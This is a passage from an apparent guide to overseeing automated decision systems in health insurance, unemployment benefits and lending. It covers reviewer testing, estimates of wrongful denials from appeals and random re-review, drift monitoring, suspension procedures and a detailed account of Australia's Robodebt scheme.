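The best test of human review uses hidden cases with known answers. An independent panel selects closed cases on which its members agree, and the committee's staff add them to reviewers' queues, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation. Reviewers should know about the programme but not which cases are tests. The set needs wrong approvals as well as wrong denials, or reviewers will learn that the safe answer is to disagree. The system must also block any letter to a real patient about a test case.

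A reviewer who catches 12 of 30 wrong recommendations has a measured catch rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. That range is too wide to justify disciplining anyone. Results pooled across the whole team are much more precise, and the committee needs them to decide whether the safeguard works.

Disagreement rates are easier to collect, and managers can estimate the expected rate from the validation results. In the base-rate example, 51 of every 100 flagged requests met the criteria. A reviewer who disagrees with only two of every 100 flags must therefore be letting at least 49 wrongful denials through. Managers should compare reviewers only if the reviewers receive similar cases, preferably assigned at random, and should look into unusually high rates as well as low ones. They shouldn't turn the expected rate into a target, because reviewers could meet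 it by disagreeing at random.

The system can record how long a reviewer takes to decide a case after opening the file, and which documents she opens. A short time may be enough for a simple case, and a long time may include a break. But if half of all denials take less time than it takes to open the clinical notes, the committee can conclude that reviewers made those denials without reading the notes.

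An organisation can measure how much the AI's recommendation influences reviewers by hiding it in a random half of cases until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Suppose reviewers deny 8% of cases when they can't see the recommendation and 14% when they can. An independent panel can then reread samples from both groups to check whether the extra denials were correct. UnitedHealthcare's committee could have used this test in 2021 to find out why denials rose with its new model.

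The committee should also ask what happened to the ten reviewers who disagreed with the model most often. If several have lost bonuses or moved to other work, the other reviewers already know that management wants them to agree with the model.

### Testing notices and appeals

A reason is specific enough if the person can tell which fact decided her case and what evidence would change the result. "Not medically necessary" is too vague. In a useful notice, the insurer might explain that it ended coverage because a therapist noted on Monday that the patient could climb stairs alone. If she fell on the stairs on Tuesday, she would then know to send evidence of the fall.

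The organisation can give 20 notices to outsiders and ask them to name the deciding fact, the criterion and the evidence that would help. It should also compare the reasons in a sample of notices with the reviewers' notes, because a clear notice can still give the wrong reason, as Earnest's menu of reasons allowed.

Medicare Advantage patients can file a fast appeal when their nursing facility coverage is about to end. According to CMS, the case goes to an outside reviewer, and the insurer must prove that ending coverage is correct and give a specific, detailed explanation. The first notice doesn't have to include that explanation, and UnitedHealth Group notes that patients receive it only if they appeal. They therefore have to decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasons for the decision.

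She also has little time to appeal. The facility must deliver the notice at least two days before coverage ends, and she must appeal by noon on the day before it ends. If the notice comes on Wednesday and coverage ends on Friday, she has until noon on Thursday. A stroke patient may not be able to read the notice or make the call by then. She can appeal late, but if she stays and loses, she may have to pay for every day after Friday. An insurer could include the detailed explanation in the first notice and give a week's warning without a change in the rules.

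To test an appeal, the organisation can pay former claimants or patients to complete it under realistic conditions:

- with only a mobile phone, and no printer or car;
- from a hospital bed, or through a relative who has no paperwork proving authority to act;
- in a language other than English;
- without paying a doctor or lawyer for a letter.

People testing the appeals process should record how long it takes, how many calls go unanswered, and where they would have given up. The committee then compares the time to a decision with how long a person can wait. A correct decision after 60 days is of little use to someone whose rent is due in ten, so a benefits agency should consider continuing payments until the appeal ends. The person who hears the appeal shouldn't have taken part in the denial, and should be able to accept new evidence and reverse the decision without a manager's permission.

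A patient can also win an appeal and soon receive another notice. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients this had happened to and how soon after the appeal the next notice came. Insurers can count these cases from their own records. Before sending a second notice, they should require a new assessment that shows what has changed, so that patients don't have to keep appealing on the same grounds to stay covered.

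## Measuring wrong decisions in operation

Once a decision system is in use, the organisation mostly learns about wrongful denials when people contest them. A patient too ill to appeal, a claimant who misunderstood her letter and a borrower who went to another lender look the same in the records as someone who didn't qualify. The number of appeals therefore depends on people's ability to contest a decision as well as on the quality of the decisions.

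### What appeals can and cannot show

In June 2024, the 19 Medicare Advantage insurers studied by HHS OIG denied 12% of requests for admission to nursing facilities. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed their decisions in 95% of those appeals. According to LeadingAge, the 19 insurers cover 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees.

That doesn't mean 95% of the denials were wrong, because nobody tested the 82% that went unappealed. Suppose for now that every overturned denial was an error and every upheld one was correct. Of 10,000 denials, people appeal 1,800 and insurers overturn 1,710. The total then depends on the other 8,200:

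- If all 8,200 were correct, 1,710 denials were wrong, or 17.1%.
- If a fifth of them were wrong, that adds 1,640, for a total of 3,350, or 33.5%.
- If all of them were wrong, the total is 9,910, or 99.1%.

If a is the share of denials that people appeal, o the overturn rate and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong is

ao + (1 − a)u

Appeal records supply a and o but not u, which here has more than four times the weight of o. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the decisions not appealed would be mostly correct. But patients who are confused, alone or very ill may be less likely to appeal, and they often have the greatest need for care, so u could also be high.

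KFF gives the same figures for two more intensive kinds of care, which makes it possible to work out the same limits:

| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Lowest share of denials that were wrong | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
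| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

Out of every 100 requests, appeals reverse about two denials for nursing facilities, seven for inpatient rehabilitation and eight for long-term care hospitals. The minimum share of denials that are wrong is similar for all three, but insurers deny a much larger share of requests for the last two. A committee that looked only at overturn rates would instead worry most about nursing facilities.

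Later stages of appeal reveal even less about wrong decisions because few people reach them. In the individual insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, people whose insurer rejects their appeal can ask for an outside review. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* counts at least 5,881 such requests, or 4% of rejected appeals.

### Why insurers overturn their own denials

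An insurer may overturn a denial because its reviewer made a mistake, or because the hospital later sent something missing from the original request, such as a therapist's note. In the second case, if the patient met the criteria all along, she was wrongly denied even though the reviewer judged the file correctly. Retraining the reviewer would not prevent such denials. The insurer needs a better request form, or a rule that staff must telephone the hospital before denying an incomplete request.

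A patient's condition can also get worse while she waits, so a denial on Monday may have been correct even if she clearly qualified by Friday.

KFF suggests that insurers may also concede appeals to protect a plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. Losing at the next stage, before the independent reviewer, hurts that rating. When few patients appeal, conceding to those who do may be better for the insurer than risking a loss. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. That rate could mean that the original decisions were very poor, that the company concedes almost every appeal, or both.

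So even the 17.1% minimum may be too high. If a third of the overturned denials were correct when the insurer made them, it would fall to 11.4%.

The overturn rate is also a poor target for managers. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. According to emails obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, its stated goal was "making the correct decision early in the process". Such a tool could help patients if reviewers used it to recheck doubtful denials. But if an insurer used it only to approve requests from people likely to appeal, its appeals and overturns would fall without helping anyone else.

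### Checking a random sample

An organization can estimate u by taking a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed, and having qualified people decide the cases again. HHS OIG used this method in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, then removed cases that didn't belong in the study. It estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

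Insurers had already reversed some of these wrongful denials within three months, mostly after appeals. The reversed cases made up 3% of all denials. About another 10% were wrong and still in force, so roughly three-quarters of the wrongful denials had gone uncorrected. Every wrongful denial in the sample that someone had appealed was overturned.

Appeal data give a very different figure, with insurers overturning about 75% of the denials that people appealed from 2014 to 2016. The two figures cover different years, and the older one includes refusals to pay for care already given, but most of the gap probably arises because the denials people appeal are not typical.

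Some of the errors in the sample had causes that could also have affected people outside it. One insurer traced a wrongly refused payment to software that had failed to send the claim to a person, and told the inspectors that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. Another insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it allowed only one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. Medicare has no such limit, so the insurer could have wrongly refused a walker to anyone with a cane.

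The 13% estimate also has weaknesses. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is at least four percentage points either way. The reviewers knew that the insurer had denied every case, and they saw only the records the insurer supplied. When a doctor thought the care was medically necessary, a panel of three doctors discussed the case, but a doctor who agreed with the insurer didn't have to consult anyone. That probably made the estimate lower than if every case had gone to the panel. Insurers could also dispute what counted as an error, because Medicare's guidance at the time didn't make clear when they could add their own clinical criteria.

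LeadingAge reports that the inspectors plan to review a sample of case files on post-acute care, which should show how many of the recent denials were wrong. An insurer can do the same for its own cases without waiting for them, and can make the review blind:

1. Staff draw cases at random from everything the insurer denied in the quarter, in full or in part.
2. They mix in a similar number of approvals, so that reviewers can't guess the original decision. This also measures wrongful approvals.
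3. They remove the model's score, the first reviewer's notes, the decision and any appeal.
4. Two clinicians who had no part in the original decision judge each case separately, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The clinicians record whether the original file showed that the patient met the criteria. Staff then obtain any missing records, and the clinicians decide whether she actually met the criteria on the date of the denial.

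The last step separates reviewers' mistakes from missing documents. Both produce wrongful denials, but different people have to fix them.

Reviewers in a blind study also make mistakes, and these can inflate the result. Suppose 10% of denials are wrong and the clinicians misjudge 5% of both the correct and the wrong denials. They will correctly identify 9.5% of all denials as wrong and mistakenly label another 4.5% as wrong, so the measured rate will be 14%. The committee should therefore see how often the clinicians disagreed with one another.

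### How many cases to check

For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed is

n = 1.96²p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the expected share of wrong denials and d is the margin of error. The 1.96 means that the estimate will fall within the margin of the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. If p is 10% and d is three percentage points, then

n = 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 385

If two clinicians each spend 20 minutes on every case, reviewing 385 denials takes about 260 clinician hours. Reviewing the same number of approvals as well would double that, though a smaller sample of approvals may be enough.

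Halving the margin to 1.5 points requires four times as many cases, about 1,540. The total number of denials has little effect on the sample size unless it is small. For a three-point margin, an insurer with a million denials needs about 385 cases, and one with 2,000 needs about 320. The number of comparisons has a much larger effect, because measuring each of three contractors within three points requires about 385 denials from each.

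A smaller organisation could check 96 denials a quarter. Each quarter's estimate would have a margin of about six points, too wide to reveal most changes, but the four quarters together would give the annual rate to within three points.

### How unemployment agencies do it

US unemployment agencies already check their denials through Benefit Accuracy Measurement, a programme in which every state must take part. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026) explains that states select random samples of paid and denied claims each week, and independent state investigators audit them.

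*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, describes how this works for denials. Each year, investigators check at least 150 cases per state for each of three kinds of denial. "Monetary" denials concern past earnings, "separation" denials concern why the job ended, and "nonseparation" denials cover other grounds, such as not looking for work. The investigators conduct new interviews and collect new evidence, so they can find errors that a review of the original file would miss. But they examine only the ground on which the state denied the claim.

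Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of all unemployment insurance denials were improper. In 2023, the share of monetary denials that were improper was 11.3% nationally, 25.6% in California and 34.8% in Georgia. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page now lists tables for 2024, so these aren't the latest rates.

Breaking the rates down shows where to look for the cause. Most states must consider a worker's more recent wages if she didn't earn enough in the usual period. O'Rourke reports that 7% of monetary denials nationally came after a state had recalculated a claim without applying such an alternative period, and that 56% of these were improper. That works out to about 36% of all improper monetary denials. In California, the equivalent group accounted for about two-thirds of them, although that estimate rests on only 27 sampled cases.

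California also shows why a committee must define what it counts. Investigators found some kind of error in 97% of the state's monetary denials. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were failures to follow the procedure for alternative periods when the worker didn't qualify anyway. Those failures need fixing, but they didn't make the denials wrong.

A sample report from the U.S. Department of Labor is a useful model for a committee because it gives the margin of error next to each rate. Of 128 monetary denials in its example, 11.55% were improper, plus or minus 5.95 points. For separation denials, the rate was 0.76%, plus or minus 1.48 points. That range extends below zero because the usual formula for the margin is unreliable when there are very few errors. The 0.76% rate amounts to one error in 131 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

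The specimen also gives an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. Committees should ask for both figures, because the full rate measures the quality of first decisions and the adjusted rate measures how many people still lack benefits they qualify for.

### The repayments lenders never see

An insurer can check a denial because the evidence about the patient already exists. A lender can likewise check refused applications for wrong data, such as another person's debts in the file. But it can't check the model's main prediction, whether the applicant would repay, because it sees repayments only from people it lent to. If the model overestimates the risk of lending to seasonal workers, the lender refuses them and so never gets the repayment records that could reveal the error. Retraining the model on the lender's own loans repeats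 the problem.

If a lender refuses people with a 10% risk of default, it expects that nine out of ten of them would have repaid, so denying someone who would have repaid isn't necessarily wrongful. The committee should look for groups whose real risk is much lower than the model's estimate.

The most direct test is to approve a few refused applicants at random. Suppose a lender normally refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8%. For the test, it lends to 400 people chosen at random from those with estimates between 8% and 12%, which average 10%. If 20 of them default, the rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about two points, so the model's estimates were roughly twice the actual rate. If each default costs $1,500 and the 10% estimate is right, the lender should expect to lose about $60,000, before counting the interest it earns.

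The test has limits:

- It reveals nothing about applicants above 12%.
- The result applies only to loans of similar size and price, because a larger loan is harder to repay.
- The lender may wait a year or more for the result, and the economy may have changed by then.
- It is too small for most group comparisons. With 200 borrowers in each of two groups and default rates around 5%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four points.

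Borrowers who default also bear some of the cost, so the lender should exclude anyone who plainly can't afford the loan and keep the loans small.

Data from other lenders are cheaper. A credit bureau may be able to show whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Suppose 600 of 2,000 refused applicants got a similar loan, and 24 of them (4%) defaulted. Another lender chose those 600, perhaps because it knew something good about them. Depending on how many of the other 1,400 would have defaulted, the default rate for all 2,000 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 71.2%. The loan terms may also have differed, and a high interest rate can itself cause a default. But if the model had predicted that 12% of those 600 would default, the gap between 12% and 4% is a good reason to run the random test.

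Lenders also use statistical methods to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, based on approved applicants with similar files. These methods assume that the two groups would repay at similar rates. A lender can't test that assumption without lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

### What averages hide

UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate for prior authorization barely changed between 2019 and 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the rates for different kinds of care:

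| UnitedHealthcare requests | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% |

Based on the number of requests, the company denied post-acute care about 22,000 times in 2019 and 74,500 times in 2022. This increase was not apparent in the average denial rate because post-acute care is a small part of all requests. If it made up 3% of requests, a 14-point rise in its denial rate would add only 0.42 points to the overall rate, and a fall in the denial rate for other services from 7.26% to 7.13% would reduce the net increase to 0.3 points.

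A rise this large should have led someone at UnitedHealthcare to reread a sample of the denials, even though it doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong or that software caused them. The subcommittee found no sign that patients' need for post-acute care had fallen. It emphasises that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare, but the denial rate for nursing facilities had already risen from 1.4% to 4.1% in 2020, before naviHealth took over.

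A committee that watches only for changes in the denial rate could miss other problems. CVS's denial rate for nursing facilities was steady, at 18.8% in 2019 and 19.7% in 2022, but it was higher than UnitedHealthcare's in both years. Over the same period, the number of post-acute requests that CVS put through prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while its enrolment grew by roughly 40%. As a result, its nursing facility denials rose from about 22,000 to 37,400. The committee therefore needs to see the denial rate, the change in that rate and the number of people denied for each service.

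It should also watch the number of requests. If doctors stop asking for a treatment because they expect a refusal, the denial rate may fall while fewer patients get care.

Outsiders can't yet make these comparisons routinely. KFF reports that CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect data by plan and service and expects to make the collection mandatory starting in 2027, but that the data won't be available for several years.

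### Drift and the population stability index

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Drift is a change in the cases, the data or the model's accuracy after deployment. It may begin when a factory closes and thousands of people with unusual work histories claim benefits, or when a hospital changes how it codes diagnoses.

Many lenders look for drift with the population stability index, which compares the scores a model gives now with those it gave during validation. The scores are divided into bands. If e is a band's share of cases at validation and a its share now, the index is the sum over all bands of

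(a − e) × ln(a/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model scores how likely a request is to fail the coverage criteria:

| Score | Share at validation | Share this quarter | Difference | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 40% | 30% | −0.10 | −0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 20% | +0.05 | +0.288 | 0.014 |
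| 0.6 to 0.8 | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | +0.405 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5% | 10% | +0.05 | +0.693 | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.107 |

As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher suggests that the model needs new validation. However, with five bands and only 100 cases in each period, chance alone produces an index of about 0.08 on average.

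The index of 0.107 in the example is barely high enough to attract attention. But if the insurer flags requests that score above 0.8, it now flags twice as many as before. A committee should look at the share of cases on each side of the threshold as well as the index.

The index also misses several kinds of failure:

- **The model was wrong from the start.** The index measures change, so a constant error such as MiDAS's averaging of wages would score zero.
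- **The criteria changed.** If Medicare starts to cover a treatment more widely, the scores may look the same while many more of the high-scoring requests qualify.
- **Groups moved in opposite directions.** Higher scores for one group can cancel out lower scores for another.
- **A data feed failed quietly.** If software replaces missing wages with a typical amount, the scores can still look normal.

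The index also can't distinguish a harmful change from a good one, such as an outreach campaign that brings in more people who qualify. The committee should pair it with the share of missing records and the results of the blind re-review. The re-review also shows whether the scores are still accurate probabilities.

### A sample quarterly report

The report below is for an imaginary insurer that received 10,000 nursing facility requests in a quarter. Its staff handled half and a contractor the rest. The triggers are examples, and each committee should set its own before it sees any results.

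| Measure | This quarter | Own staff / contractor | Trigger | Who must act | To the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate | 12%, up from 9% a year ago | 9% / 15% | Change of 2 points in a year | Head of coverage decisions | Yes |
| Wrongful denials in blind re-review | 11% of 385 denials | 6% / 14% | Above the board's limit of 10% | Oversight committee | Yes |
| Wrongful approvals in blind re-review | 5% of 385 approvals | 5% / 5% | Above 8% | Head of coverage decisions | No |
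| Chance of denial for patients who meet the criteria | 6% for nursing home residents, 1.4% for others | 4% / 8% for residents | One group at twice the rate of another | Validation team | Yes |
| Appeals | 18% of denials appealed, 70% of those overturned | 55% / 79% overturned | Over 50% overturned, or appeals down by a quarter | Appeals manager | No |
| Appeals that take 10 days or more | 17% | 16% / 18% | Above 5% | Appeals manager | No |
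| Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | 60% of 200 hidden test cases | 70% / 50% | Below 80% | Head of clinical review | Yes |
| Population stability index | 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.10 | Model's owner, then validation team | No |
| Requests with missing records | 3% | 2% / 4% | Twice the usual 2% | Data manager | No |
| Overdue actions from earlier reports | 2 | 0 / 2 | Any | Committee chair | Yes |

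The committee should start with the contractor's files. The contractor's wrongful denial rate is more than twice that of the insurer's own staff, its reviewers catch fewer wrong recommendations, and the scores on its cases have drifted further. These differences matter more than the overall wrongful denial rate, which at 11% is only just over the limit and could be partly due to chance.

Nursing home residents make up only about 3% of requests, so a general sample would contain too few of them to compare with other patients, and staff would have to sample more. According to LeadingAge, some insurers said they denied residents more often because residents could receive nursing or therapy in the home where they already lived, and others said that some residents were too impaired to take part in daily therapy. LeadingAge suspects that the motive is money, because a resident who goes back without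 a covered stay costs the plan less. Any of these reasons could apply to a particular patient, and denial rates can't show which one does. Blind re-review of residents' cases could show how many met the criteria.

The figures for slow appeals and for the share of denials appealed match the June 2024 results. LeadingAge reports that appeals took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more. A fall in appeals is a trigger because it may mean decisions have improved or a new notice has made appealing harder. The appeals manager should sort overturned denials by cause, such as reviewer mistake, missing document, change in condition or concession.

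A trigger should allow for chance. With a sample of 385 and a limit of 10%, a system with a true rate of 5% would almost never exceed the limit, and one with a true rate of 15% would exceed it more than 99 times in 100. A system at exactly 10% would exceed it about half the time. With ten measures and several splits, one or two triggers a quarter may be false alarms. Crossing the limit should therefore lead to a second sample and a written explanation within about ten working days, while the committee decides whether the harm is serious enough to suspend the system at once.

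The subcommittee made a similar recommendation to regulators. It suggested that CMS set a threshold for how much an insurer's denial rate for a service can rise in a year before triggering a focused audit.

A lender could use the same layout, replacing the coverage re-review with a check for wrong data in refused applications and adding the default rate among applicants it approved at random. A benefits agency would add the number of people whose payments it delayed or tried to reclaim, and the number of letters that came back undelivered.

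The board needs only the five lines marked "Yes", on one page, with the previous four quarters alongside. From these, directors can see whether the organisation is denying more people, how many of those denials are wrong, who bears the errors, whether human review works, and whether managers have done what they promised. The page should also include any other measure that crosses its trigger in two consecutive quarters. If the re-review is late or cancelled, its line should stay on the page, with the result left blank and the person responsible named.

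## Stopping a system and correcting its decisions

An oversight committee that finds a serious fault can protect people only if it can stop the system. Without that power, it can only advise the system's owner, who may have promised savings that depend on keeping the system running. US federal agencies must stop a high-impact system that breaks the rules in M-25-21, and the EU's AI Act will require organisations to suspend a high-risk system that presents a risk. Both sets of rules leave most of the procedure to the organisation.

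### How a suspension works

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 2,000 claims a week. An appeals officer notices that three people who were refused benefits in the same week have wages on file from an employer they never worked for.

A measurement can trigger a stop, such as a rate of wrongful denials above the board's limit, but waiting for the next quarterly report to show it would take too long. The agency should therefore list events that justify a stop by themselves. These might include the same unexplained error in several unrelated cases, a broken data feed, a tribunal ruling against the method, or legal advice that the system is probably unlawful.

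Someone has to be able to stop the system on the day a problem appears, so the committee could let its chair, the head of appeals or the manager on duty suspend it without anyone else's approval. The committee would then meet within five working days. Only the committee could restart the system, because a premature restart can harm thousands of people, while a needless stop usually delays decisions by a few days.

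Whoever stops the system chooses one of the replacements the committee approved before launch. Caseworkers could take over the decisions, staff could restore the previous system, or the agency could approve claims by default and check them later.

Staff then freeze every denial that the fault may have affected, going back to the last date they know the data were sound. They hold letters that haven't been sent. If a denial would end someone's payments, the payments continue, and if the agency is already collecting a debt, it pauses collection and extends the deadline for appeals. Legal time limits for new decisions still apply, so staff can't leave those claims in a queue.

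The agency tells its call centre, the appeals body, the supplier and the board committee the same day. It also tells debt collectors and anyone else acting on its decisions, because they will otherwise continue. It sends claimants a short letter saying that it is rechecking their case and that they don't need to do anything.

Before a restart, the owner has to identify the cause of the failure, and validators run the repaired system on the cases that failed and on a fresh random sample. If they find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. It therefore takes about 60 error-free cases to rule out an error rate above 5%, and about 300 to rule out one above 1%. The committee should also see a list of the people affected and a date for correcting their cases, since interest in old cases fades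 once new ones are being processed. It could then restart the system on a tenth of claims, with staff checking every denial.

### The harm of stopping and the need for a fallback

If a caseworker can decide 40 claims a week, an agency that receives 2,000 claims a week needs 50 caseworkers to replace the software completely. With only 25, the backlog grows by 1,000 claims a week, and after four weeks 4,000 people are waiting. A month without a decision can be as bad as a refusal for someone with no savings.

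Suppose the fault causes 100 wrongful denials a week. With 25 caseworkers, a full stop prevents those 100 denials but delays 1,000 people, so it does less harm than continuing only if a wrongful denial is more than ten times as bad as a delay. That may be true if denials take months to reverse, but the committee can't assume it.

Stopping only the denials is often much better than stopping the whole system. Suppose the software refuses 300 claims a week, including the 100 wrongful denials. The agency could let it continue approving claims and have caseworkers decide those 300 afresh, which would take eight people and create no backlog. This works only if the approvals are reliable and the caseworkers start from the evidence rather than the software's answer.

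The agency has to arrange for those eight people before launch, because the savings usually come from cutting the staff who could do the work by hand. A few years later, the remaining staff may not know how to do it. The owner should subtract the cost of the fallback from the savings she presents to the committee, and staff should practise using the fallback for a day or two each year. Amsterdam was able to drop Smart Check after its pilot partly because it still had caseworkers to choose which applications to investigate.

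### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and relied on averaged income until November 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. Staff used to check about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, but under the scheme the department sent 20,000 letters a week. If someone didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that income evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the average was too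 high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded repayment of the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | Income per fortnight while on benefits | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit paid per fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
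|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$75 | A$500 | A$5,525 |

The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring her false debt to about A$6,078. Averaging also understates her earnings for the time she was working, but that doesn't reduce the debt because she wasn't claiming benefits then.

Income averaging requires steady earnings. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data by Professor Whiteford, who found that almost no recipient with earnings had completely stable ones. Human Services had reason to know this before launch. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and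 Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small. By late January 2017, Human Services had nevertheless used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

The department had no adequate fallback either. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would use its online process. When that process failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to deal with enquiries.

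The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide. It was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### The chances to stop it

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. The Commission's findings show at least nine points at which senior people in the two departments, or bodies above or outside them, could have acted:

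| When | Warning | Who could have acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Social Services' lawyers had advised that averaging might conflict with the law | The minister and Cabinet | The minister approved further work, and Cabinet's spending committee approved a version that didn't mention averaging |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond | Head of Human Services | A manager held back the written results, and the scheme went ahead |
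| January 2017 | False debts filled the news, and the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice | Head of Human Services and ministers | The department paused averaging for some people, but the Commission found that its head stopped work on the advice |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the legal basis | Heads of both departments and the Ombudsman | Officials withheld the 2014 advice and then misrepresented it, and the Ombudsman didn't challenge the scheme's legality |
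| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough to prove a debt | Senior lawyers and appeals managers | They didn't appeal, and the department kept averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | Head of Human Services | The department never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that the law didn't allow averaging | Senior officials at Social Services | The department paid for the advice but left it as a draft |
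| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for one woman's averaged debt | Head of Human Services | The department took five months to send the question to the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averages couldn't prove a debt without other evidence | Head of Human Services and the minister | The minister learned of the advice five weeks later, and averaging ended on November 19 |

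The pause in early 2017 came closest to a real suspension, though accounts differ. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Human Services paused the online system in January and resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April. The summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes a narrower pause, from February to August, for people who had received a first letter but hadn't started or finished the review. Human Services made the system easier to use and added a manual step before averaging, but didn't fix averaging itself. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful, although the report relied on assurances from departments that had misled the Ombudsman.

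When the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a debt, Human Services corrected that person's case but continued averaging everyone else's income. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the departments avoided publicity by not appealing to the tribunal's second level, because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. The official in charge of benefit appeals admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

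Staff warnings were no more effective. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a help desk and two more senior managers that the process couldn't find all the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but the Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

Most of these warnings went to people under pressure to deliver savings. The government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and Alan Tudge, the minister in charge in 2017, believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to continue. An oversight committee with a veto would have needed to see the tribunal rulings and question the lawyers itself, because some officials were willing to mislead Cabinet and the Ombudsman.

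The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but didn't refer them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal court. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet.

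### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. The decision covered every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had appealed. In November the government settled a class action. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports compensation of A$112 million for 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each.

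Payments went out in September 2022, according to a timeline by the claimants' lawyers that the blog North Coast Voices copied. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the government hadn't handed over during the case, and claimants appealed the settlement in September 2024. The government later agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

TRT World puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The refunds and the two settlements total about A$1.4 billion, including legal and administrative costs for the second settlement, so TRT World's figure probably includes cancelled debts. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, but the Commission estimated that Robodebt saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement.

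### Correcting past decisions

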